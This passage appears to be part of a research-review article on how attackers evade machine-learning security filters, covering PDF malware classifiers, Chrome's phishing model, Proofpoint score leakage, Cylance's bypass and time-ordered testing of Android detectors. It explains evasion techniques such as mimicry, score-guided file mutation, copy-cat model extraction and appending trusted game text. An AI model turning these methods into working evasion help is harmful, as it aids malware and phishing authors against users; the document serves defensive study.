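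The two kinds of attack differ because some lists of features correspond to no possible file. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov ran an attack in feature space on a malicious PDF. The algorithm's output described a file of −426,760 bytes whose author field had a length of zero but contained eleven characters. The file they built had 26,782 bytes and an eleven-character author field.

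Features also depend on one another. A longer author name makes the file larger, which changes the relative position of everything else in it. Smutz and Stavrou had tested PDFrate against a simulated attacker who gave its most important features random values typical of legitimate documents, which severely reduced its accuracy. Šrndić and Laskov got a similar result when they changed the feature values directly. This test overestimated the attack, which had little effect when they built actual files, partly because they could control only five of the ten features involved.

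Checking the second condition takes more work. A scanner that recognises malicious code can confirm that the code is still in the file, but not that a PDF reader will run it. Xu and colleagues tried such a scanner, Wepawet, and found that it accepted many files that no longer worked. So they opened every changed file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a vulnerable version of Adobe's reader, and checked that the file tried to contact the same internet addresses as the original.

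A sandbox can also miss malware that works. Of 9,688 malicious PDFs that appeared to contain networking code, only 1,414 showed network activity in the sandbox. Some of the rest may have needed a different environment, and others may have detected the sandbox and suppressed their network activity. These misses make an attack look less successful than it is, because the researchers discard files that would have worked elsewhere.

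### Attacking PDFrate with partial knowledge

PDFrate had a public website that scored any uploaded PDF. Šrndić and Laskov used published descriptions to rebuild 135 of its features and found a way to change 68 of them. PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes for patterns instead of reading the file as a PDF reader does, so Šrndić and Laskov could add dummy content that PDFrate counted and PDF readers skipped, leaving the exploit untouched.

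All their simulated attackers knew the features. Some also had the training data, knew which type of classifier PDFrate used, or both. An attacker without the training data collected PDFs of his own, and one who didn't know the type of classifier trained a support vector machine as a stand-in. They tried two methods:

- **Mimicry.** The attacker copies as many features as he can from a legitimate document. He does this with 30 different documents and uploads the version that his own classifier scores lowest.
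- **Descent on the stand-in.** The attacker lowers the score g of his support vector machine step by step. He minimises g(x) − λ × p(x), where p(x) measures how common lists like x are among legitimate documents and λ sets how much this counts. Without the second term, he might end up with a list that has a low score but resembles no real document.

The attacks started from 100 malicious files in PDFrate's own training data, which should be the hardest to disguise. PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. Mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score to about 42%, and gradient descent on the stand-in lowered it to about 34%. An attacker who also knew the training data and the type of classifier lowered it to 28% with mimicry. Knowing the features therefore helped most, and knowing the training data and classifier type added surprisingly little.

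Having the training data did let the attacker predict how well he would do. His own copy of PDFrate gave the disguised files a median score of 29%, almost the same as the real PDFrate's score. When he knew the type of classifier but had to train his copy on his own data, the copy gave them 18% and PDFrate gave them 37%. Keeping the training data secret wouldn't have stopped him, but it would have left him less sure of success.

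Šrndić and Laskov chose PDFrate partly for its weaknesses. Its makers had documented most of its features, and the version in the study was never retrained. Šrndić and Laskov note that the features of better-known malware detectors were secret or much harder to control, so the drop in PDFrate's scores doesn't show how those detectors would have done.

### A vaccine against one attack

In 2012, Smutz and Stavrou proposed a simple form of adversarial training as a defence, which Šrndić and Laskov called vaccination. It used a single prepared attack rather than the repeated rounds in Li and Vorobeychik's later work.

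Vaccination worked very well when the defender correctly anticipated the attack. Šrndić and Laskov first vaccinated a copy of PDFrate against the random values that PDFrate's developers had tested, and it resisted them. Then they attacked it with mimicry, and its accuracy on the disguised files fell below 10%. Vaccinating it against mimicry restored its resistance to that attack. A defender who tested only the attack he trained on would have concluded after the first test that the filter was safe.

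### Random edits guided by the score

The makers of PDFrate could have stopped the dummy-content attack by having PDFrate read files the way PDF readers do. Xu and colleagues developed an attack that doesn't need a flaw like this. The attacker can see the classifier's score for any file he submits and has a few legitimate PDFs, but doesn't know how the classifier works.

He starts with copies of his malicious file and makes random changes to the tree of objects in each. A change deletes an object, inserts one from a legitimate document, or replaces one with another. Most random changes are useless and many break the exploit, so the method depends on selection. The sandbox identifies the broken files, which get the lowest possible rating. Against PDFrate, the rating of a working file is

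fitness = 0.5 − score

A positive number means that the file works and the classifier labels it benign. Otherwise, the program changes the best files again in the next round and replaces the broken ones with the original or an earlier good version. It also saves series of changes that worked and tries them on other malicious files.

Xu and colleagues took their test files from Contagio, a public collection of malware for researchers. Of its 10,980 malicious PDFs, 1,384 worked in the sandbox and could be taken apart and reassembled without breaking. Both classifiers detected 500 of these, which became the starting files. They used Šrndić and Laskov's open-source copy of PDFrate. The table includes accuracy figures from Xu and colleagues' conference slides.

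| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 0.9976 | 0.9996 |
| False negative rate, no attack | 0.0000 | 0.0056 |
| False negative rate under attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Evasive files found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Time to evade with all 500 files | under 6 days | about 2 days |

The attack succeeded against both classifiers with all 500 files. It ran on one ordinary desktop computer, and most of the computing time went to running the sandbox. Inserting one page from a legitimate document alone got 155 of the files past PDFrate.

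One file with no fonts had a PDFrate score of 0.998. After the program inserted several page objects, the file had 70 fonts, its number of objects had risen from 11 to 230, and its score had fallen to 0.43. Resetting only the font count to zero would have raised the score by 0.39, far more than resetting any other feature, because the classifier had learned to treat files without fonts as suspicious.

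A false negative rate of 1.0 means that the search always succeeded eventually, not that the classifiers would have missed all malware in use. The attacker saw exact scores, could submit unlimited files, and faced an operator who never reacted. The exploits were already old in 2016, relying on flaws catalogued in 2007 and 2009, and the sandbox ran Windows XP. The figures describe two research classifiers of that period, not the products of 2026.

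### Why Hidost fell

Hidost's makers designed it to resist evasion. Xu and colleagues quote the makers' claim that the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack" raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. The makers admitted they had no rigorous explanation for this robustness. They suspected that Hidost is hard to attack because the transformation from the paths an attacker can change to the score is complicated and mathematically hard to invert.

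An attacker who can query the classifier can change the file, check the new score, and keep the change if it helped, without having to work out which file would produce a given set of features. Hidost's features made this easier, because deleting an object deletes its path and so changes the classifier's input directly. In PDFrate, the same deletion also shifts the positions and average lengths of other objects, so its effects are harder to foresee.

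The earlier test had also limited the attacker to adding paths, on the assumption that deleting anything would break the exploit. Xu and colleagues found that many objects typical of malicious files were optional, and 2,098 of their 2,859 evasive files had lost at least one path. Deletion explains only part of the failure, since the other 761 files evaded Hidost with additions alone. The additions that Hidost's makers tried had failed, but a search guided by the classifier's score found others that worked.

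Even before any evasion, Hidost detected only 502 of the 1,384 working files, or 36%, while PDFrate detected 1,378. PDFrate had the advantage of training data from the same collection. Taking the files apart and rebuilding them may also have changed their structure in ways that hurt Hidost more. Whatever the cause, Hidost's held-out accuracy of 0.9996 was a poor guide to how it would do on malware from a different source.

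Xu and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could prepare files on one classifier and use them against the other. Files made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 starting files, but files made to evade PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two. Extra pages change PDFrate's counts a great deal, but Hidost only records whether a path occurs. Their slides also report two tests on Gmail's scanner, which let through 135 and 179 of 380 files. An attacker may therefore not need to query the filter he wants to evade if he can practise on one that examines similar features.

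### Accept or reject is enough

*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) showed that attackers can still find files that evade a classifier when its score is hidden. The attacker sees only the classifier's label and has a sandbox and a program that makes random changes to files. Xu and colleagues had thought that hiding the score might make their own search infeasible.

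As in Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters, a single verdict tells the attacker very little when his file is far from the threshold. Dang and colleagues' solution was to measure distance in changes. If the program keeps changing a malicious file at random, the exploit will break after some number of changes, m, and the classifier will accept the file after some number, r. The difference is the gap:

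gap = r − m

If the gap is negative, the classifier accepts the file while its exploit still works, so the attack has succeeded. For one file, the exploit broke after about 42 changes, but Hidost accepted the file only after about 60, so the gap was 18. The attacker tries several random series of changes, picks those with the smallest gaps, and starts again from a point partway along them. He can find both points in a series by repeatedly halving the interval, because a broken exploit almost never starts working again and an accepted file is rarely rejected later. In a series of 64 changes, this takes about six tests instead of 64.

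This method also got all 500 files past both classifiers. Against PDFrate, it needed at most 494 queries for most files and up to 786 for the rest. Trying random series of changes until one worked took up to 450 times as many queries.

Dang and colleagues also made the classifiers stricter by lowering their thresholds, and limited each attack to about 2,500 queries. They compared their method with Xu and colleagues' method, which still had access to the scores but could no longer reuse changes that had worked on other files. The table shows the share of files that evaded detection.

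| Classifier and threshold | Verdicts only | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate, 0.40 | 67% | 52% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 35% | 26% |
| Hidost, −0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| Hidost, −0.50 | 86% | 72% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 62% | 50% |

The attacker with less information did better. Dang and colleagues suggest that this is because the gap reflects how close the exploit is to breaking, while the classifier's score doesn't. They also point out that a score that rates working malware as harmless is a poor guide.

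Stricter thresholds reduced evasion more than hiding the scores did. PDFrate's makers had reported that moving the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly affected accuracy, because most files scored close to 0 or 1. But in scores they later published for 6,000 legitimate PDFs from 2013 and 2014, the version of PDFrate trained on Contagio files rated 1.4% of the PDFs at 0.5 or higher and about 6% above 0.25. A mail provider that blocked everything above 0.25 would have blocked about four times as many legitimate documents as one that used a threshold of 0.5.

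The attack also leaves traces, since hundreds of similar files from one sender are unusual. Dang and colleagues suggest that a classifier could keep a record of the files it receives and look for such series, but they didn't test this. An attacker who practised on his own copy of a similar classifier would send the target far fewer files.

### When the trees disagree

Smutz and Stavrou's reply to these attacks was to let PDFrate admit doubt. In *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, Smutz and Stavrou (2015) measure how far the trees agree. If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", the agreement is

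A = 2 × |v − 0.5|

A is 1 when all trees vote the same way and 0 when they split evenly. If A is below 0.5, meaning v is between 25% and 75%, PDFrate labels the file "uncertain". The file with 70 added fonts had a score of 0.43, so A was only 0.14, and the new rule would have flagged it as uncertain.

Disagreement among the trees is a useful warning because they rely on different features. An attacker who controls a third of the features can change the votes of the trees that depend on those features, but many other trees will vote as before. Ordinary files usually get a clear majority. Smutz and Stavrou found that the most important condition for this to work was giving each member of the ensemble a random subset of the features.

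They repeated the attacks of Šrndić and Laskov, using 100 malicious files for each attack. The table shows how many files PDFrate classified as legitimate with the usual threshold of 0.5, and how many it still classified as legitimate when it could also label files "uncertain".

| Attack | What the attacker knew besides the features | Passed, usual threshold | Passed, with "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
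| Mimicry | nothing | 72 | 2 |
| Mimicry | type of classifier | 85 | 7 |
| Mimicry | training data | 74 | 10 |
| Mimicry | both | 95 | 33 |
| Descent on stand-in | nothing | 99 | 7 |
| Descent on stand-in | training data | 99 | 4 |

These attackers didn't know about the new rule and had no reason to continue once their files scored below 0.5. If the provider holds back uncertain files, a file must score below 0.25 to get through, and an attacker who knows this can aim for that score. Experiments by Dang and colleagues with stricter thresholds suggest that the attacker would succeed less often and need more queries, but the strictest threshold they tested was 0.35.

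Somebody also has to deal with the uncertain files. On 12,000 newer PDFs, half of them malicious, a version of PDFrate trained on more than 100,000 documents was uncertain about 3.7%. When uncertain files were not counted as missed, its false negative rate fell from 3.6% to 1.6%. The older version, trained on 10,000 Contagio files, was uncertain about 18.9%, and its false negative rate fell from 34.8% to 14.0%. An operator can therefore use a rising share of uncertain files as a sign that a classifier has become outdated, even before anyone has labelled the new files. Smutz and Stavrou consider this one of the method's main benefits.

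The warning fails when the trees agree on the wrong answer. In an attack called reverse mimicry, Maiorca and colleagues had hidden malicious content in a legitimate document instead of making a malicious one look legitimate. Smutz and Stavrou tested 100 files in which the hidden content was a whole malicious PDF in compressed form. The newer version of PDFrate classified 81 as legitimate and was uncertain about the other 19. PDFrate didn't decompress the content, so its features described only the harmless outer document, and counting the votes differently could not make up for the missing evidence. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the inner PDF, the same classifier gave it a score of 100%.

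### Features an attack must conserve

Xu and colleagues doubted that removing weak features would repair either classifier, because all of the features were probably weak. They recommended features based on what a file does, which an attacker can't change without disrupting the attack. Šrndić and Laskov had similarly called for features that represent the cause of the harm instead of its side effects.

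In 2019, Liang Tong and colleagues, including Li and Vorobeychik, developed this idea for PDF detectors. They called a feature conserved if an attacker can't change that feature alone without destroying the file's malicious function. Their method uses adversarial training in feature space, so nobody has to build or run a file, but it doesn't let the simulated attacker change conserved features. The classifier learns to rely on these features because they are the only evidence that survives every simulated attack.

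Tong and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training in feature space gave structure-based detectors such as Hidost only limited protection against attacks with real files, but worked better for content-based detectors such as PDFrate. Protecting the conserved features improved both kinds. The resulting classifiers also resisted several attacks, whereas PDFrate after vaccination had resisted only the attack it was trained on.

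Knowledge of the PDF format is not enough to identify conserved features reliably. Most of the exploits relied on scripts, but the random search of Xu and colleagues lowered the number of script keywords in 10,728 of its 16,985 evasive files, and all of them still worked. Adobe's reader ran the scripts even when the keyword that PDFrate counted was missing. A designer who assumed this feature was conserved would have trained the classifier to rely on something the attacker could remove. The only reliable check is to remove the feature from working malware and run the modified file in a sandbox, and the result may depend on the reader program or the kind of exploit.

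## Commercial filters studied from outside: Google's phishing filter, Proofpoint and Cylance

The makers of PDFrate and Hidost had published descriptions of their classifiers, but companies usually keep the features and weights of their commercial filters secret, partly to make attacks harder. Between 2016 and 2019, outside researchers still learned enough about three such filters to get malicious web pages, emails and programs past them.

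### Google's phishing filter

Google's Chrome browser compares each page's address with lists of known malicious sites. New phishing pages, such as a copy of a bank's login form, aren't on these lists yet, so Chrome also ran a learned classifier on the user's computer. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, a 2016 conference paper by Liang, Su and colleagues, examined this classifier when Chrome had over a billion users.

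They found that it used logistic regression, like one of Lowd and Meek's spam filters, but with rules in place of single words:

log odds of phishing = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ × Vᵢ₁ × Vᵢ₂ × …

The filter had 2,130 weights W. The first was a constant, and each of the others belonged to a rule that combined one to four features of the page's address, structure or text. Each feature's value V lay between 0 and 1, and was 0 if the page lacked the feature, so a rule counted only when all its features were present. One rule raised the log odds by up to 2.5, and another lowered them by up to 1.3.

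If the log odds were below zero (a probability below 50%), Chrome showed the page. Otherwise it sent the address to Google's servers, which could examine the page more thoroughly, and blocked the page if they confirmed that it was phishing. An attacker whose page passed the simple filter on the user's computer therefore also avoided this second examination.

The model was on every user's machine, so Liang and colleagues could read the weights from memory while the browser ran. Google had stored only a one-way hash of each feature, as Yudkowsky recommends for passwords. Hashing protects passwords that are hard to guess, but the filter's features included common phrases and parts of web addresses, and anyone can hash a long list of those and look for matches. Using ordinary text in seven languages, the researchers identified 292 of the 432 phrases in under nine hours. With further lists they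 recovered 815 of all 1,009 features, which gave them 84.8% of the rules in full and another 9.2% in part.

They then took the 100 latest phishing pages from PhishTank, a public site that tracks them, and tried to disguise each one by adding features with negative weights. A single kind of feature was enough for every page. The table shows how many they had to add.

| Kind of feature added | Fewest | Average | Most |
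|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Page structure | 1 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Phrases in the text | 1 | 3.7 | 17 |

All 100 disguised pages opened normally in the latest version of Chrome. One page that imitated a bank's login form had a phishing score of 0.9986 (log odds of about +6.6). Adding six phrases reduced the score to 0.2784 (log odds of about −1.0).

Removing five or fewer incriminating features also worked for each of the 100 pages, but it required more calculation because the researchers had to recompute the score for each possible deletion. A feature can belong to several rules, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. Deleting it switches off all of them, so the score may fall less than expected or even rise.

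Liang and colleagues report no reply from Google, but they discuss an earlier paper in which Google's developers argued that a phisher couldn't disguise his page without making it less useful or less like the site it imitates. That argument fails if he can hide the added features from visitors, as the researchers could. However, the experiment's 100% success rate applies only to one component of Chrome in 2015, and Google could still add a disguised page to its list of malicious sites once it learned of the page in some other way.

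### Proofpoint's visible scores

Proofpoint runs its mail filter for organisations, so an outsider can't examine the model on their own computer. But the filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security collected these scores and trained a copy of the filter on them. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes their published code as a tool for stealing scored datasets and building a "copy-cat model".

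Copying a model from its outputs is ordinary machine learning with an unusual source of labels. Let xᵢ be a message and sᵢ the score that the target filter gave it. The attacker chooses the copy g that comes closest to the target's scores, for example by minimising

Σ [g(xᵢ) − sᵢ]²

The attacker doesn't need to know which messages are really spam, because he wants to reproduce the filter's scores, including its mistakes. Exact scores make this easy. If the filter is linear, the weight of "phoneme" is the score of a message containing the word minus the score of the same message without it. He can therefore calculate the weights of 1,000 words and the constant from the scores of about 1,001 well-chosen messages.

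PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case record from the research organisation MITRE, describes the two researchers' method. The headers contained several scores, and they chose one that was related to the others and ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in each message. They then searched this copy of the filter for the words that raised or lowered its score most, and used the results to write malicious emails that the real filter scored as safer. According to the record, these emails got past the filter, but the record gives no success rate or number of test messages.

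The search for influential words is the same as the good-word attack, except that the attacker can run it on his own computer, trying a million messages on the copy without the mail provider seeing any of them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that some preparations of this kind are hard to prevent because attackers make them offline.

The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* lists the visible scores as a security flaw in versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low, and explains how scores could reach outsiders. Some customers let the filter accept mail for addresses that didn't exist, and their mail servers then returned the message to the sender with the scores still in its headers. Graham-Cumming had named such non-delivery reports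 years earlier as a source of feedback for spammers. Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail for unknown addresses at the filter, and said they could also switch the header off without making the filter less effective.

Proofpoint's other arguments concern how much a copy is worth:

- The copied score was an intermediate result that the product didn't use directly to block spam. This weakens the attack only if the intermediate score is a poor guide to the final verdict, and Proofpoint doesn't say how closely the two agree.
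- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. A copy goes out of date only as far as the updates change the weights of the words it learned, and a rule against one new campaign may leave most of them alone.
- The vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, which updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient. This is the most persuasive argument, and resembles Graham's view that good words differ from person to person. An attacker who collects scores from one set of mailboxes would learn less about the others.

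Proofpoint cites no test of the attack against the newer engine. The public record therefore shows that the scores leaked and that a copy was useful against the older engine, but not how much extra spam or phishing an attacker could have delivered to a typical customer.

### Cylance and the trusted game

Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that classified programs with a neural network. Like Chrome's filter, the model was on the customer's machine. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber, a small Australian security firm, analyzed it.

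The product turned each program into a list of 7,000 numbers, x, and multiplied it by three matrices, A, B and C. After each multiplication it applied a function, written here as h, that squeezes large values into a limited range:

score = h₃(C × h₂(B × h₁(A × x)))

The first two steps each produced 256 numbers, and the last produced a score from −1 for the most malicious files to +1 for the most harmless. The product logged this score multiplied by 1,000. Skylight found a way to call the scoring engine directly, so it could get an exact score for any file without contacting Cylance or fully decoding the model.

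A second mechanism could override the network's score. It compared each program with a few dozen stored profiles and, if the program was close enough to one of them, treated it as trusted or malicious. Skylight suspected that Cylance had added the profiles to correct the network's mistakes. SC Media, a trade publication, also suggested that Cylance might have included the profiles of trusted programs to avoid false positives.

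Skylight first considered making malware resemble a trusted profile, but gave up because the comparison depended on thousands of features, some very hard to change. However, one of the trusted profiles was named after a popular online game. From this, Skylight guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to classify the game correctly, and that the network had learned to treat text from the game as a sign of a harmless program.

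When Skylight added text from the game to a known tool for stealing passwords, the logged score rose from −852 to 999. The same text got all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 past the classifier. In a larger test, the product rated 340 of 384 malicious files from online collections (88.54%) as harmless. The standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points for a random sample, but Skylight doesn't say how it chose the files. Skylight also ran some modified programs on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them.

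Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance first. Loeb (2019) criticised it for this in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Three days after publication, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the flaw but rejected Skylight's term "universal bypass", saying that the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The term was too strong, since the method failed on 44 of 384 files, but it still worked on most of them.

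BlackBerry said it had added checks for signs of tampering to the program that extracts the features, changed the model to detect when some features had a disproportionate influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It corrected the scoring on its own servers first and promised to update customers' machines within days.

CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, adds that Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests. The advisory doesn't explain the difference, which may come from testing different files. Even the lower rate would be enough for many criminals, because someone with four malicious programs, each with an independent 50% chance of passing, would get at least one through 94% of the time.

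CERT/CC expected the patch to block the published text and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the classifier by manipulating the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as those that recognise faces, and knew of no public evidence on how much the structure of files limits an attacker. The attacks on PDFrate and Hidost had already provided some such evidence for PDFs.

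After the repair, BlackBerry commissioned SE Labs, an independent testing company, to test the enterprise product against widespread malware altered with Skylight's technique and others. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the latest version detected every variation. The announcement doesn't say how many files SE Labs used, or whether the new version blocked more legitimate programs. On 7 September, seven weeks after publishing the original attack, Skylight Cyber reported that it still worked against the home edition. Skylight couldn't check the enterprise edition because it had no access to it.

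### From good words to trusted software

Adding text from a trusted game to a malicious program could help it get past Cylance's classifier, just as adding words common in legitimate email can help spam get past a filter. Harmless features could outweigh malicious ones even though Cylance's neural network wasn't a linear filter.

The antivirus attack was easier in two respects. Adding a hundred words to a spam message may put off its readers, but nobody reads the text inside a program, and the computer ignores it when it isn't part of the instructions, so the attacker loses almost nothing by adding more. He also doesn't need to understand the malware. CERT/CC warned that unsophisticated attackers could use the method on any program they had, since they didn't have to rewrite it.

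Attackers can exploit an allowance for trusted software when it depends on features they can copy. Suppose an antivirus program wrongly blocks a popular game because it scores 1 point above the threshold. The developers retrain the model with a heavy penalty for this mistake, and the easiest way for the algorithm to avoid the penalty is to give the game's distinctive text a total weight of −3. The game now scores 2 points below the threshold. Held-out accuracy improves, because only the game contains this text in the test data. But a malicious file that scored 2 points above the threshold will also pass if its author copies the text into it.

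A safer exception would identify the game by a cryptographic hash of the entire file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so the exception can't cover malware that contains some of the game's text. But the developers would need a new exception whenever the publisher updates the game. Cylance's stored profiles were a compromise that tolerated small differences, and Skylight found them hard to imitate. If Skylight's guess about the retraining is right, its attack exploited the exception that the network learned rather than the stored profiles.

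The defender can also stop a classifier from counting any feature as evidence of harmlessness. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* included a malware detector whose weights could not be negative, so it looked only for signs of malice. In a linear filter with this restriction, adding a feature can never lower the score. The restriction also lowers the detection rate, as Jorgensen and colleagues found when they made their spam filter ignore everything except spammy words. Legitimate programs do some of the same things as malware, and a classifier that can't count their other features in their favor must either block some of them or raise its threshold and miss more malware.

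### What secrecy is worth

Secrecy did make the attackers' work harder. In all three cases, specialists had to find out how the product worked, and Liang and colleagues also needed hours of computing. But attackers only have to do this work once, and the result works against everyone who uses the same model. The effort required is also falling. In *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026), Chester, a security researcher who has long taken antivirus products apart by hand, describes using language models to speed up the work.

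A classifier is harder to protect when it runs on the customer's machine. The vendor can hide the code or make it harder to read, but the machine must still run it, and its owner can watch. Liang and colleagues examined such measures and concluded that protecting a classifier in the user's hands was an open problem. They didn't think it much better to spread the weights over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them, because someone who knows the model can easily find enough features to change.

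Keeping the model on a server prevents this direct inspection and lets the vendor fix mistakes faster, as BlackBerry did with its own servers. But sending every page to a server for scoring would slow the browser and reveal everything the user reads to the server's owner. Chrome avoided most of the delay and loss of privacy by combining a local filter with a check on the server, but the local filter, which attackers could inspect, determined which pages the server checked.

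A vendor whose model runs on a server can also hide scores and limit queries. PromptRiskDB reproduces MITRE's advice that both measures make it harder for an attacker to build an accurate copy. If a linear filter uses 1,000 words, an attacker can work out every weight exactly from about 1,001 scores. A verdict of "spam" or "legitimate" carries at most one bit of information, so learning each weight to a precision of ten bits from verdicts alone would take at least 10,000 of them.

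But an attacker rarely needs a complete copy. Lowd and Meek's simpler attack needed well under 10,000 verdicts to find a list of good words, and Dang and colleagues needed even fewer to disguise a PDF. Hiding scores therefore works best with a limit on queries, which is effective only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. Neither measure helps if the attacker practises on a different model. PromptRiskDB also reproduces a case in which researchers prepared malicious files against a substitute model, and most of them then got past the real antivirus model.

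Updates can make what an attacker has learned about a model useless, but only if they are frequent and change the features the model relies on. If an attacker needs two days to analyze a model and the vendor replaces it every thirty, the attacker has 28 days to use the results. Chrome regularly downloaded a new model, but once the researchers had built their lists of phrases and addresses, they could have checked them against each new version within hours. Changing the features is also difficult, because the phrases that distinguish legitimate pages from phishing change slowly. Cylance was in a weaker position because, as Skylight notes, vendors of such products advertised that a model could go for years without an update.

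Skylight and CERT/CC both recommended combining learned classifiers with other methods, such as signatures of known malware and checks elsewhere on the network, so that an attacker who defeats the model still has to get past other defenses. CERT/CC also advised developers to test their models with publicly available attack tools.

Secrecy makes it hard for customers to find out whether a vendor has done so. In a June 2026 description of its detection systems, Proofpoint (2026) withholds its training methods "in order to protect proprietary detection methods". The company says it tests new models on labelled data and then runs them alongside the current ones on live mail, as Bursztein recommends. Both tests measure performance on messages whose senders haven't yet had a chance to respond to the new model. Proofpoint mentions no test in which anyone tries to get past a new model.

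## Android malware detectors tested in the order of time

Developers often choose a detector's test data at random, so the detector trains on some items newer than those it is tested on. This can't happen in real use. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this inflates the scores of Android malware detectors. They used AndroZoo, a public archive of millions of dated apps.

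### Drebin and the random split

One of the detectors they tested was Drebin, a well-known research system that inspects an app without running it. It records, among other things, the permissions the app requests and the system functions it calls. Drebin is a linear filter with yes-or-no features, like the two spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked, but a support vector machine sets its weights. Its developers had tested it by randomly splitting their apps ten times, each time training on about two thirds and testing on the rest.

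Malware comes in families, groups of closely related programs, and a detector trained on one member of a family often recognises the others. Splitting a dataset at random into training and test sets puts members of almost every family in the training set, but in real use new families keep appearing after training.

Suppose researchers collect 100 malicious apps a month for a year. From October on, a new family makes up 60 of each month's 100 apps. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of malicious apps from families it has trained on and 20% of the others.

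- **Random split.** The detector trains on 900 of the 1,200 apps and is tested on 300. About 135 of the new family's 180 apps end up in the training data, so the detector knows every family in the test. It catches 285 of the 300 apps, or 95%.
- **Time-ordered split.** The detector trains on the 900 apps from January to September and is tested on the 300 from October to December. It catches 114 of the 120 apps from old families but only 36 of the 180 from the new one. Its detection rate is 50%.

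Both tests use the same apps and learning algorithm. The random split measures how well the detector would do if it could train on December's malware before being tested on apps from October.

### Three rules for a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The legitimate and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. If the legitimate apps are newer, the detector may simply learn to recognise functions that Google added to Android recently.
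3. The test data must contain about as large a share of malware as the detector would meet in use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and they settled on 10%.

The third rule matters because researchers usually report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of blocked apps that are malicious:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A detector's F1 score depends on the share of malicious apps in the test. A detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, tested on 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, blocks 80 malicious apps and 18 legitimate ones, for an F1 score of 0.81. If 900 of the apps are malicious, the same detector blocks 720 malicious apps and two legitimate ones, and its F1 score rises to 0.89. The published score of 0.99 for MaMaDroid, the second detector in the study, was due to a test in which 86% of the apps were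 malicious.

A single score for the whole test period also hides any decline. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore compute the F1 score for each of the N test months and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call the area under time (AUT):

AUT = 1 / (N − 1) × Σ [F1(k) + F1(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6, the same as a steady 0.6, so the monthly scores are still worth reading.

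### How far the scores fell

The 2018 study used 129,728 apps, training the detectors on those from 2014 and testing them on those from 2015 and 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and two more years. The table shows F1 scores when malware makes up 10% of both the training and test data. The random split here divides the apps into ten parts and tests the detectors on each part after training them on the other nine.

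| Test | Drebin, 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid, 2014–2016 | Drebin, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Legitimate and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| All three rules kept | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Drebin's score fell by more than a third in the first study and by almost half in the second. The order of time may not explain the whole drop, because the random split also gave the detector far more apps to train on. But the size of the training set can't explain why the score kept changing after training. In the longer study, Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first quarter of 2015 and 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017.

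Breaking the second rule inflated the scores in the first study, but in the second study it lowered Drebin's score to well below the realistic figure. Mismatched dates can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is.

Kan and colleagues also corrected a conclusion of the shorter study. Over two years, a neural network that used Drebin's features had outperformed Drebin itself, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58. Over four years, there was almost no difference (0.49 against 0.50), because the network's advantage was mostly limited to the second year.

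AUT based on F1 doesn't reflect how much worse a false positive may be than a miss. Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 55%. Over four years, the number of missed malicious apps fell from 13,251 to 10,409, but the number of blocked legitimate apps rose almost fourfold, from 3,201 to 12,053. AUT rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, although an app store probably wouldn't consider the change an improvement.

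### What it takes to keep up

Retraining the detector every month on all the new apps is the obvious remedy, but somebody has to label the apps first. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labeling the 71,988 apps they used for monthly retraining over two years would take about 900 working days.

Active learning reduces the labeling work by having analysts label only the apps that should improve the detector most. Both studies chose the apps the detector was least certain about, which for Drebin are those with scores closest to the threshold.

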